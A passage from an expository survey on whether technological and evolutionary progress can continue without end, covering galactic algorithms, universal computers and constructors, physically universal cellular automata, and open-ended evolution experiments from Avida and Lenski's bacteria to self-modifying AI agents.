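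Other gains have come more from better data than from better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using every combination of public methods and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. They warn that this probably undervalues the methods, which mainly helped by making much larger training runs possible.

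The need for scale can also delay the benefit of a discovery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if developers have enough computing power to use them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have little effect until developers had built more computers.

### Galactic algorithms

Galactic algorithms are faster than older methods only on inputs too large ever to arise in practice. To see how this happens, suppose an old method takes *a* × *n*<sup>*p*</sup> steps on an input of *n* items and a new one takes *b* × *n*<sup>*q*</sup>, where *q* is smaller than *p* but *b* is larger than *a*. The new method is faster only when *n* is greater than (*b*/*a*)<sup>1/(*p*−*q*)</sup>. If *b* is ten times *a* and the exponent falls from 3 to 2, the new method is faster for inputs above ten items. If the exponent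 falls only to 2.9, the input must exceed 10<sup>10</sup> items.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams give a new algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. It lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992, which saves about 1.6 percent of the steps for a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors. If the new constant were just twice the old one, the algorithm would be faster only for lists of more than 2<sup>1,250</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>376</sup>. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the actual constants "enormous".

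They also lowered the exponent in the running time for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, this saves about 1 percent of the running time for a billion points. An earlier algorithm by Ryan Williams cuts the running time by a factor of 2<sup>*c*√(log *n*)</sup>, where *n* is the number of points and *c* is a constant. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, that factor would be about 44 for a billion points, and the new algorithm would overtake Williams's only for networks with more than 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> points.

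Both results come from a faster way to compare sets, which Anthropic's model Claude discovered and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Suppose we have two collections of *N* sets, all drawn from the same *D* elements, and want to know how many elements the sets in each of *N*<sup>2</sup>/√*D* particular pairs have in common. Checking those pairs one by one takes about *N*<sup>2</sup>√*D* steps. Fast matrix multiplication can compare all *N*<sup>2</sup> pairs in slightly more than *N*<sup>2</sup> steps. The new method skips the parts of that multiplication that affect only unwanted pairs, and takes about *N*<sup>2</sup>/*D*<sup>0.063</sup> steps.

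To guarantee this saving, *N* must be at least *D*<sup>18</sup>. With 100 elements, each collection would need at least 10<sup>36</sup> sets, and the method would save about a quarter of *N*<sup>2</sup> steps, again ignoring constant factors.

Theorists care most that the exponents fell at all. The 3SUM hypothesis and a similar one for shortest paths had ruled this out, and researchers had used them to explain why many other problems seemed hard. They would show that a faster algorithm for some problem would also give a faster one for 3SUM, and conclude that the problem probably had no faster algorithm. With the 3SUM hypothesis gone, that conclusion has lost its support. For example, it is again an open question whether a computer can check *n* points for three on a line with an exponent below 2.

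Many of these arguments also work in the other direction, so a faster algorithm for 3SUM or shortest paths gives faster algorithms for other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore improved the exponents for dozens of problems at once, including comparing tree-shaped data such as RNA structures. These improvements are of theoretical interest, but the algorithms have the same enormous constants. The exponents can probably be lowered further, but nobody knows whether a practical version exists.

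### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length or cost that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song proved that an algorithm can find one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the number of links. Theorists had wanted such an algorithm for decades.

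There was little left to gain in practice. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had found an algorithm that uses random choices and takes time proportional to *m* on average. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one without random choices that takes about *m* × α steps, where α grows very slowly with the size of the network. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

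People already had an algorithm of the new kind. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* explains that Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had designed one that is as fast as possible, except for a constant factor, but nobody could work out how fast that was. Khanna, Putterman and Song showed that the number of comparisons needed is proportional to *m*, which implies that the running time of the 2002 algorithm is too. People could have written a program that used the algorithm before this was known.

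*Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) reports that the first explicit version of the new bound was 944 comparisons per link. Kruskal's 1956 method sorts the links by cost and adds each one unless its ends are already connected. For a million links, it needs at most about 19 comparisons per link. Because 944 is such a large constant, that bound improves on Kruskal's only for networks with more than about 2<sup>945</sup> links.

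Zadeh then lowered the bound to 5.824 comparisons per link, which is below the bound for Kruskal's method on networks with more than about 110 links. But this count leaves out all the work between comparisons, which includes exhaustive searches, so a program that makes fewer comparisons could still be much slower. For some networks, other methods need even fewer comparisons. A 2012 version of Prim's algorithm, for example, needs at most about 3.2 per link for a network with a million links among 10,000 points.

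Zadeh also proved that some large networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per link, so no future algorithm can reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than a factor of about 3.5.

### Matrix multiplication

Researchers have found both practical and galactic algorithms for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2×2 tables of numbers the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, but Strassen's method takes only seven. A program can apply the method to larger tables by dividing each one into four blocks, treating each block as a single number, and using the same method to multiply the blocks. This lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.81.

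Strassen's method requires some extra addition and subtraction. An improved version by Shmuel Winograd takes about 6*n*<sup>2.81</sup> operations, compared with about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> for the ordinary method, so it needs fewer operations once the matrices have more than about 300 rows. With 10,000 rows, it needs about half as many. Moving data reduces the benefit, but programmers do use Strassen's method on large matrices.

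Later methods with lower exponents have had no such use. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of Don Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 algorithm or its successors, whose constants are too large. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the record exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. For matrices with a million rows, that change by itself would save about 0.2 percent of the operations. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, contributed about 40 percent of the reduction.

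The exponent of 2.25 that OpenAI reached two months later is a much larger improvement. If a method with that exponent had the same constant as Strassen's method, it would multiply matrices with 10,000 rows using about 170 times fewer operations than Strassen's. The exponent alone does not show whether any method can come close to that reduction.

AlphaEvolve has also searched for better ways to multiply small matrices. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 sizes tested and improved on it for 14. The most famous improvement was for four-by-four matrices. Using Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 using complex numbers. Other researchers soon extended this to ordinary numbers.

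Saving one multiplication in 49 lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. But Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* that the first version for ordinary numbers had a constant of 10.84, compared with 6 for Winograd's version of Strassen's method. The new algorithm would have needed fewer operations than Winograd's only for matrices with more than about 10<sup>17</sup> rows.

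Dumas and colleagues reduced the constant to 5.67 by reusing intermediate results and converting the matrices to a more convenient form before and after the multiplication. The same kind of conversion reduces the constant for Strassen's method to 5. With these constants, the newer method needs fewer operations for matrices with more than about 4,500 rows. With 10,000 rows it would need about 1 percent fewer, though the extra work of converting the matrices might cancel out that saving. An algorithm can therefore stop being galactic even if its exponent stays the same.

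AlphaEvolve produced its most useful savings without improving an exponent. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the system had found a better way to divide the large matrices used in training its Gemini models. This made one important multiplication routine 23 percent faster and reduced total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. These savings of 1 and 0.7 percent are smaller than the 1.6 percent that the new 3SUM algorithm would save on a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors. But Google measured its savings on computers already in use, after all overheads, and they apply to work it does every day.

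## Universal computers and universal constructors

Better algorithms let a machine do more in the time available, but a new kind of machine might do something that no algorithm on existing machines could do. Nobody has built such a computer. Engineers have made computers vastly faster since Turing described his universal machine in 1936, but that machine could compute every function that today's computers can, given enough time and memory.

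### How one machine runs every program

A universal machine treats the description of another machine as data. Turing's four-state example, which prints 0 and 1 on alternate squares, consists of four instructions like "in state A, print 0, step right and enter state B". To imitate it, the universal machine keeps the list of instructions on its own tape, along with the example's current state and a copy of the example's tape, with a mark on the square it is scanning. It then repeats three steps:

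1. Read the recorded state and the marked symbol.
2. Search the list for the instruction that applies.
3. Change the symbol, move the mark and record the new state, as the instruction directs.

The universal machine's own instructions stay the same whatever it imitates. A machine with a thousand states only needs a longer list.

Imitation takes extra time because the universal machine has to go back and forth between the list and the marked square. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that the slowdown can be small. A machine with two tapes can imitate *t* steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about *t* log *t* steps. Imitating a million steps therefore takes about 20 million steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the imitated machine.

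Quantum computers have not enlarged the set of computable functions. A list of 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers describes the state of *n* quantum bits, and each operation changes those numbers by simple arithmetic. An ordinary computer can do the same arithmetic and find the probability of every possible result to any desired accuracy. But it would need about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers for 50 quantum bits, and for 300 it would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could therefore make feasible some calculations that are impractical on ordinary computers, which would be a new capability in practice, but it could not solve the halting problem.

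### What a stronger computer would need

Hypercomputation means computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. One imaginary device would take half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within one second. It could solve the halting problem by running any program and switching on a lamp if the program stopped. If the lamp was still off after a second, the program would never stop. But every step from the 144th onward would be shorter than the Planck time, the scale at which current physical theories break down. Another proposal is to read the digits of Omega from some physical quantity, but that would require measurements of unlimited precision.

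Nobody has proved from logic alone that it is impossible to build a machine that computes functions a Turing machine cannot. In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) argues that the laws of physics determine which functions are computable, and that different laws would make different functions computable. On his view, the fact that a Turing machine can compute whatever other machines can is a discovery about our universe.

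If hypercomputers were possible, there could be an endless series of new kinds of machine. A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs could not solve it for programs that use the device, because the same contradiction that prevents an ordinary program from solving the halting problem would arise again. Solving it for those programs would take a stronger device, which would have the same limitation, and so on forever. As far as anyone knows, physics does not allow even the first of these devices.

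### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann looked for a machine for building things, analogous to Turing's universal machine for computing. Such a machine, called a universal constructor, can build any object in a specified class when given a description of it. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could make another as complex as itself, or more so, since factories usually make things much simpler than themselves. A machine that carried a complete plan of itself also seemed impossible, because the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on.

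*From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, describes his solution. *From Idea to Reality* lists three units, which work with an instruction tape:

- The constructor reads the tape and builds the machine it describes.
- The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- The controller coordinates the other two.

The tape describes only the three units, since the copier can duplicate the tape without a description of it. When the tape describes the machine reading it, that machine builds a second one like itself, with its own tape. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as something to copy, but von Neumann worked out this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

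The same design lets a machine build something more complex than itself. If we add the plan of a loom to the tape, the constructor builds an offspring that has the three units and a loom, and the offspring passes both on. Offspring also inherit random changes to the loom's part of the tape, but a change to the constructor's part usually leaves them unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while machines above it can make others that are equally or more complex.

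Von Neumann didn't calculate where the threshold lies. His one detailed design, for a cellular automaton, needed about 200,000 cells for the machine and its tape, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The design left out fuel, repairs and protection from damage, all of which a real machine would need.

The offspring is more complex than its parent only if we don't count the parent's tape, which already contained the plan of the loom. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a constructor that follows its instructions exactly can add almost nothing to the information in itself and its tape. New designs have to come from somewhere else, such as random changes or an inventor.

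### Building in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows in detail what a universal constructor can do. It is a cellular automaton on an infinite square grid, where each cell has eight neighbors. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A group of five live cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Enthusiasts have used gliders as signals in universal computers, and they build other patterns by colliding gliders.

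Fifteen gliders are enough to build any pattern that gliders can build, however large. *Glider synthesis*, a page on the enthusiasts' wiki, gives this as the lowest number known. The first such design, from 2018, needed 329. Since 15 gliders can build infinitely many patterns, the instructions have to be in their starting positions, and some gliders must start very far apart.

*Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains how a machine can read instructions encoded in a distance. In the original design, a signal bounces between a stationary machine and an approaching spaceship, a pattern that moves across the grid. Suppose the spaceship starts *D* cells away and moves one cell every 12 steps. The signal, a glider, moves three times as fast, so it meets the spaceship after 3*D* steps and takes another 3*D* to return. By then the spaceship has come *D*/2 cells closer. Each round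 trip therefore halves the distance, and the machine records the remainder, 1 or 0. A distance of 13 gives 1, 0, 1, 1. These digits control an arm that builds the pattern and then removes all the debris.

Every extra digit doubles the starting distance. The recipe uses about 1.2 million digits just to build an efficient arm, so the gliders must start roughly 2<sup>1,200,000</sup> cells apart. The observable universe is only about 2<sup>205</sup> Planck lengths across. To demonstrate the method on a computer, its designers had to feed in most of the digits by other means. Gliders also cannot build some patterns, such as those that can exist only at the start because no earlier arrangement of cells leads to them.

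People went on making discoveries about Life long after they knew its rule. An oscillator is a pattern that returns to its original form after a fixed number of steps, called its period. David Buckingham found a way to build oscillators of every period above a certain limit by sending a signal around a loop. A finite number of shorter periods still needed other methods. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) filled in the last missing periods, more than 50 years after Conway invented the game. A finite number of ideas was therefore enough to build oscillators of infinitely many periods.

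The computer scientist John McCarthy used Life to answer Dyson in the 2004 mailing-list debate about whether science is inexhaustible. He argued that since Life can contain self-reproducing universal computers, it could also contain physicists. They could discover, or at least conjecture, the rule that governs their world, which would complete their fundamental physics. But their mathematics could be the same as ours and therefore inexhaustible.

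McCarthy's example shows that endless mathematics does not require endless physics. It does not settle how much the physicists could go on inventing. They would still have problems to solve about their world, since no algorithm can determine for every Life pattern whether it will eventually die out, but they might have no use for most of the answers.

### Complete control over a region

A universal computer may have little power over its surroundings. Dominik Janzing (2010) proposed a stricter test in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* A cellular automaton is physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the cells outside will carry out that transformation. For example, the transformation might swap all the live and dead cells in a square, whatever pattern it contained.

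Life fails this test. Aaronson points out in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* that a single live cell surrounded by dead ones vanishes at the next step without a trace, so no machine outside the region could ever detect that it had been there. Even an automaton that never loses information would fail if it allowed impenetrable walls, because nothing outside a sealed box could affect what was inside.

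In 2014 Luke Schaeffer, a student of Aaronson's, designed the first physically universal cellular automaton. Particles move diagonally across a grid and interact only when three meet in a two-by-two square. Any finite group of particles soon separates into four clouds that fly apart forever. To transform a region, a machine outside it catches the four clouds, works out what the region originally contained, calculates the new contents and sends in particles that will form them. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) does the same with a single row of cells, and *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton* (Schaeffer, 2015) gives a quantum version.

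Complete control has disadvantages. No finite machine in Schaeffer's automaton can compute forever, because its particles eventually fly apart, and the slightest noise ruins the construction. Janzing also proved that in a physically universal automaton, where any region can undergo any transformation, no finite machine can guarantee that a region will stay in a chosen state forever. Suppose a machine could guarantee this from step 1,000 onward, whatever the rest of the grid contained. Some arrangement of the other cells would swap the region and its machine with an area more than 1,000 cells away. Influences travel only one cell per step, so the swap would finish after step 1,000, and the guarantee would fail because the region would then contain whatever had been in the distant area.

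Nobody knows whether our universe is physically universal. Aaronson notes that the answer may depend on how physicists adapt the definition to quantum theory and gravity.

### New programs and new capabilities

One possible reading of these results is that a civilization with a universal computer and a universal constructor will never need another kind of machine. On this reading, its later inventions are all programs for those two machines, just as every new Life pattern that gliders can build can be built from another arrangement of 15 gliders.

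Deutsch is much more impressed by the programs. His constructor theory, developed with the physicist Chiara Marletto, describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or, approximately, a factory. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could retain that ability.

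Deutsch argues that people can accomplish any physically possible task if they have the right knowledge. By his reasoning, if some obstacle remained no matter what people learned, that fact would be a law of nature, and the task would be impossible. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he adds that knowledge can grow without end, because every solution brings new problems and people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow.

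The first argument is nearly true by definition, and it guarantees less than it may seem to. Deutsch counts a shortage of knowledge or wealth as a merely local obstacle, even if nobody ever overcomes it. Constructor theory also assumes that any suitable network of possible tasks is itself possible. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) say that this assumption rules out any physical limit on the depth of a computation. A search through 2<sup>1,000</sup> programs would therefore count as possible, even if no civilization ever has time to finish it.

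Deutsch's universal constructor is much more ambitious than von Neumann's. It could perform every physically possible task given only a program, and would find its own energy and raw materials and maintain itself. It could build a specialized machine once and then use it at full speed, whereas a universal computer has to imitate the machine at every step. Deutsch conjectured in 2012 that the principles of constructor theory imply that such a constructor can exist. In 2026 Marletto and colleagues still expected a proof but did not have one.

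Deutsch doubts that humanity is even approximately a universal constructor, because a universal constructor carries out whatever program it receives, while people may refuse. *Origins of Life* (2017), by contrast, calls technological civilization a good approximation to a universal constructor, because it makes possible things that otherwise seem impossible, such as launching satellites.

Deutsch and those who believe in a plateau can both accept all the theorems of Turing, von Neumann and Schaeffer. They disagree about whether to count individual capabilities or only kinds of capability. Suppose a civilization has had a universal constructor for a century when someone writes the first program that makes it produce a cure for a disease. The constructor could have run that program all along, so no new kind of machine has appeared, but nobody could cure the disease until the program was written.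 Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations that someone could perform without creating new knowledge, and by that measure the program has made the civilization richer.

There are finitely many programs of any given length, so programs could keep adding capabilities forever only if they kept getting longer or people kept finding new uses for old ones.

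## Whether evolving systems produce novelty without end

Evolving systems can produce new programs without people writing each one. Evolution produced eyes, wings and brains without an inventor, and life on Earth has kept producing new forms for more than 3.5 billion years. Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving systems on computers, call a system open-ended if it keeps producing new forms without settling down or repeating. Von Neumann showed that a machine above a certain threshold of complexity can build something more complex than itself, but he did not show that such growth continues forever.

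### Closed systems with finitely many states

Bostrom points out that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either get stuck in one state or return to earlier ones. If the system follows fixed rules and has *N* possible states, at least one state must occur twice in the first *N* + 1 moments. Each state determines the next, so everything after the second occurrence repeats what followed the first.

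A cellular automaton on a closed row of seven cells has 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, states, so it must start repeating within 128 steps. For larger systems this limit hardly matters in practice. A row of 100 cells, updated a billion times a second, could in principle run for 40 trillion years before it repeated. If chance affects the system, its states need not recur in a fixed order, but their number is still finite.

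A system can avoid repetition if its memory keeps growing. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats itself, as long as someone keeps adding memory. Signals from outside can also help, because they can make the same pattern in the seven cells lead to different results at different times.

The counting program shows that a system can avoid repetition without producing anything interesting. Bostrom adds that even a system with infinitely many states may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. An endless series of engines, each more efficient than the last by an amount too small to measure, would give a civilization no new capabilities.

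### Defining endless novelty

In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues proposed measuring open-endedness with activity statistics. The activity of a component, such as a gene or a species, is the number of time steps it has survived. Some components survive by luck, so researchers also run a copy of the system in which survival is random, and ignore any component whose activity is no higher than luck could explain. Evolution counts as unbounded if new components keep passing this test and total activity grows without limit.

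By this standard, the fossil record looks unbounded. In 2001, Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of evolving creatures, also met it. But every run is finite, so the test can show only that activity has not leveled off yet. The test also measures survival, and a species can survive for a long time without doing anything that earlier species could not do.

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) base their definition on the repetition argument. They divide a system into an "organism" and its environment. The organism shows unbounded evolution if it goes longer without repeating than it could in isolation. It shows innovation if its sequence of states is one that no isolated system with a fixed rule could produce.

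The tests used rows of three to seven cells, and the rule for updating a row could change at every step to any of Wolfram's 256 rules. In one version, each part of the rule changed at random. In another, an environment of eight cells determined the rule. In a third, the new rule depended on the old rule and on the patterns in both the row and its environment. The table gives the percentage of runs that met both definitions.

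| What changed the rule | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.42 | 2.76 | 0.0005 |
| Environment alone | 42.47 | 10.43 | 0.7 |
| Row and an equally wide environment | 0.02 | 3.41 | 1.06 |
| Row and an environment 2.5 times as wide | 28.14 | 8.64 | 5.34 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that only the third version keeps working as organisms get larger, because a larger environment makes long runs without repetition more common. But "unbounded" is a misleading name for what they measured. An organism of seven cells, an environment of the same width and 256 possible rules together have about 4.2 million states, so the whole system must start repeating within that many steps. The innovation test is also easy to pass, since more than 99 percent of runs in the first two versions passed it.

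*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. The system must be novel, meaning that however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always comes later. It must also be learnable, meaning that seeing more of its past output makes any given later product easier to predict.

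A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A student of aerospace engineering could learn from a series of new aircraft designs, but a mouse could not, and an alien expert might find nothing new in them.

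This definition excludes random noise, which Bedau's statistics can filter out only with a comparison run. It doesn't require novelty to grow by any minimum amount. An observer's errors could rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, always increasing but never reaching 1, and the system would still count as novel. A system can therefore be open-ended in this sense while its novelty levels off.

### Why steady growth in complexity requires undecidability

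If open-endedness means only that complexity keeps reaching new highs, a program that counts upward forever qualifies, because larger numbers eventually have higher Kolmogorov complexity. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) therefore uses measures that give random strings a low score. One is sophistication. A short description of an object can be split into a program that captures the object's pattern and data that fills in the details, and sophistication is the length of that program. A record of coin tosses has almost no sophistication, because its description is nearly all data.

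Under one definition, a system is strongly open-ended if its complexity keeps rising and never falls back by much. A system counts as adapted here if a short program could reconstruct its environment from the system's state. If a system adapts repeatedly and its adapted states are strongly open-ended, no algorithm can work out when those states occur, and any given algorithm can identify only a finite number of them.

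To see why, suppose a program could list all the moments of adaptation. A single fixed program could then produce any adapted state from its position in the list. Many positions are numbers with patternless digits, which count as data, so the sophistication of the states at those positions would stay close to the fixed program's length, apart from a very slowly growing term. There are infinitely many such positions, so complexity would keep falling back, and the system would not be strongly open-ended.

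The same argument applies to the complete history of any program that never repeats a state. Sophistication can grow steadily only across a selection of the program's states, and no program can make that selection. This gives some support to Wolfram's idea that endless discovery depends on unpredictability, but it shows only that undecidability is necessary, not that it is sufficient, since an undecidable system could still be dull.

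Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of a strongly open-ended system, which searches for programs that run longer and longer before halting. Nobody could build it, because running it would require solving the halting problem. Their theorem covers three measures of complexity and systems with infinitely many states. They conjecture that it holds for other suitable measures, but acknowledge that Bennett's procedure for producing deep strings seems to contradict the conjecture.

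### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the first worlds of evolving programs, around 1990. He wrote a program that copied itself with random errors, and let its descendants compete for memory and processing time. Shorter programs soon evolved as parasites, using their neighbors' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Some programs also came to depend on each other. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes Tierra's behavior as interesting but limited. Its programs had little to gain except by copying themselves faster or exploiting others that did.

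In an interview in *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami called Tierra "a proof of concept". Like Tierra, Adami's own system, Avida, starts with a handwritten program that copies itself, but Avida gives programs extra processing time for useful calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a difficult ability evolves.

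Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. Programs earned faster processing by performing any of nine logical functions. Performing the simplest doubled a program's speed, and performing the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's only built-in logical operation is "not both", and a program has to use it at least five times to perform EQU.

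| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Populations therefore needed some simpler functions as stepping stones, but no particular one. In the second group, Lenski and colleagues left out each of the eight simpler functions in turn, then each pair, and EQU evolved at least once in every case. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested more programs on average than those rewarded for everything, about 21 million compared with 12 million.

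The path to EQU could also include harmful mutations. In one population, a mutation disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route.

EQU was a new capability, since the ancestor could not perform it. But only nine functions were rewarded. A program that performed all nine multiplied its processing speed by 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, and no other function would have increased its speed further. After that, its descendants could gain an advantage only by reproducing more efficiently.

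Other organisms can pose less predictable challenges than a fixed list does. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a later study with Avida, found that programs evolved more complex abilities when parasites evolved alongside them.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

Adami wanted Avida to be an experimental system like the one the biologist Richard Lenski had built with real bacteria. In 1988 Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, researchers transfer 1 percent of each culture to a fresh flask containing a little glucose, where the bacteria grow for about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so that evolved bacteria can later compete against their ancestors. Fitness is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their competitors in the same flask.

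Since the conditions never change, the bacteria might be expected to run out of improvements. Two simple curves fit the first 50,000 generations fairly well, where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

- *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4,431), which can never exceed 1.7007.
- *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)<sup>0.095</sup>, a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no limit.

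Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared the curves with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a limit predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 percent and the power law predicted 3.9 percent. The nine populations they tested gained an average of 5.1 percent.

The choice of fitness measure does not explain this result. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalyzed earlier competitions from the experiment and found the same long-term trend whether they measured fitness per generation or per daily cycle, although the two measures ranked the populations differently. Shorter experiments provide weaker evidence. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* reports that a power law was also the most probable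 model for several yeast experiments of about 500 generations, but the data did not rule out curves that approach a limit.

Growth without a limit can still be extremely slow. If the power law continued to hold, fitness would reach twice the ancestor's after about 286,000 generations (119 years) and three times the ancestor's after about 20 million generations (8,500 years). The power law's better fit also doesn't prove that fitness has no limit, because bacteria slowly approaching a high limit would produce similar data. Unless genomes can grow forever, there are only finitely many possible genomes, so one of them must have the highest fitness against the ancestor in these flasks.

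The bacteria can become fitter without gaining any new abilities. *The stagnation paradox* points out that fitness describes success against competitors, and that a fitter strain need not grow faster alone. When grown separately, Lenski's evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor, though the cells are larger.

One population did gain a new capability. After more than 30,000 generations, its bacteria began to grow on citrate, a chemical that had always been in the flasks but that the ancestor could not use as food there. None of the other 11 populations had done so when Lenski and colleagues published their 2015 results. On the experiment's website, The LTEE, Lenski writes that the bacteria proved him wrong by "discovering new ways of making a living" in such a simple environment.

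### Self-replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both started with a program designed to copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could arise from random ones. They started with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language with ten instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and nothing rewarded any particular behavior.

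In 40 percent of runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. A takeover happened within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so takeovers rarely came from a self-copying program that was there from the start. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

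A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that explanation. It used a test that detects a self-replicator as soon as it appears, before it spreads. When programs interacted, the first self-replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Completely random sampling took about 29 million, but random sampling with half of the bytes set to be instructions took only 450,000. Interaction was necessary for self-replicators to spread, but it was not an especially good way to find them.

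Whether self-replicators arise by chance depends heavily on the programming language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction that can express any computation, but no self-replicator appeared in it even after billions of runs. The shortest one written by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a variant of the language. Both are much longer than the first self-replicators that arose in other languages. A language that can express every program may therefore make useful ones very hard to find by chance.

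After the first takeover, evolution sometimes continued. When the researchers used the instructions of the Z80, a real computer chip, the first self-replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time. Others that could copy whole blocks of memory usually replaced them. With the similar 8080 chip, the self-replicators always seemed to consist of the same two bytes repeated, and nothing more elaborate appeared. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe their evidence for growing complexity as anecdotal. The later programs were better at copying themselves, but the experiments did not select for any other ability.

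### Open-ended AI systems

Some AI systems have a much richer set of tasks. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world, could practice on 25 billion task variations, and a program kept choosing ones AdA could learn from. Hughes and colleagues count AdA as open-ended for about a month of training. Its novelty then began to level off because the tasks were not varied enough and its neural network was too small. They also count AlphaGo as open-ended. It kept finding Go strategies that surprised experts, but it could only produce new ways to play Go.

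Newer systems use language models instead of random mutations to write programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after an earlier theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests its changes on programming tasks, and it keeps an archive of earlier versions so it can return to a low-scoring one that might lead to better versions.

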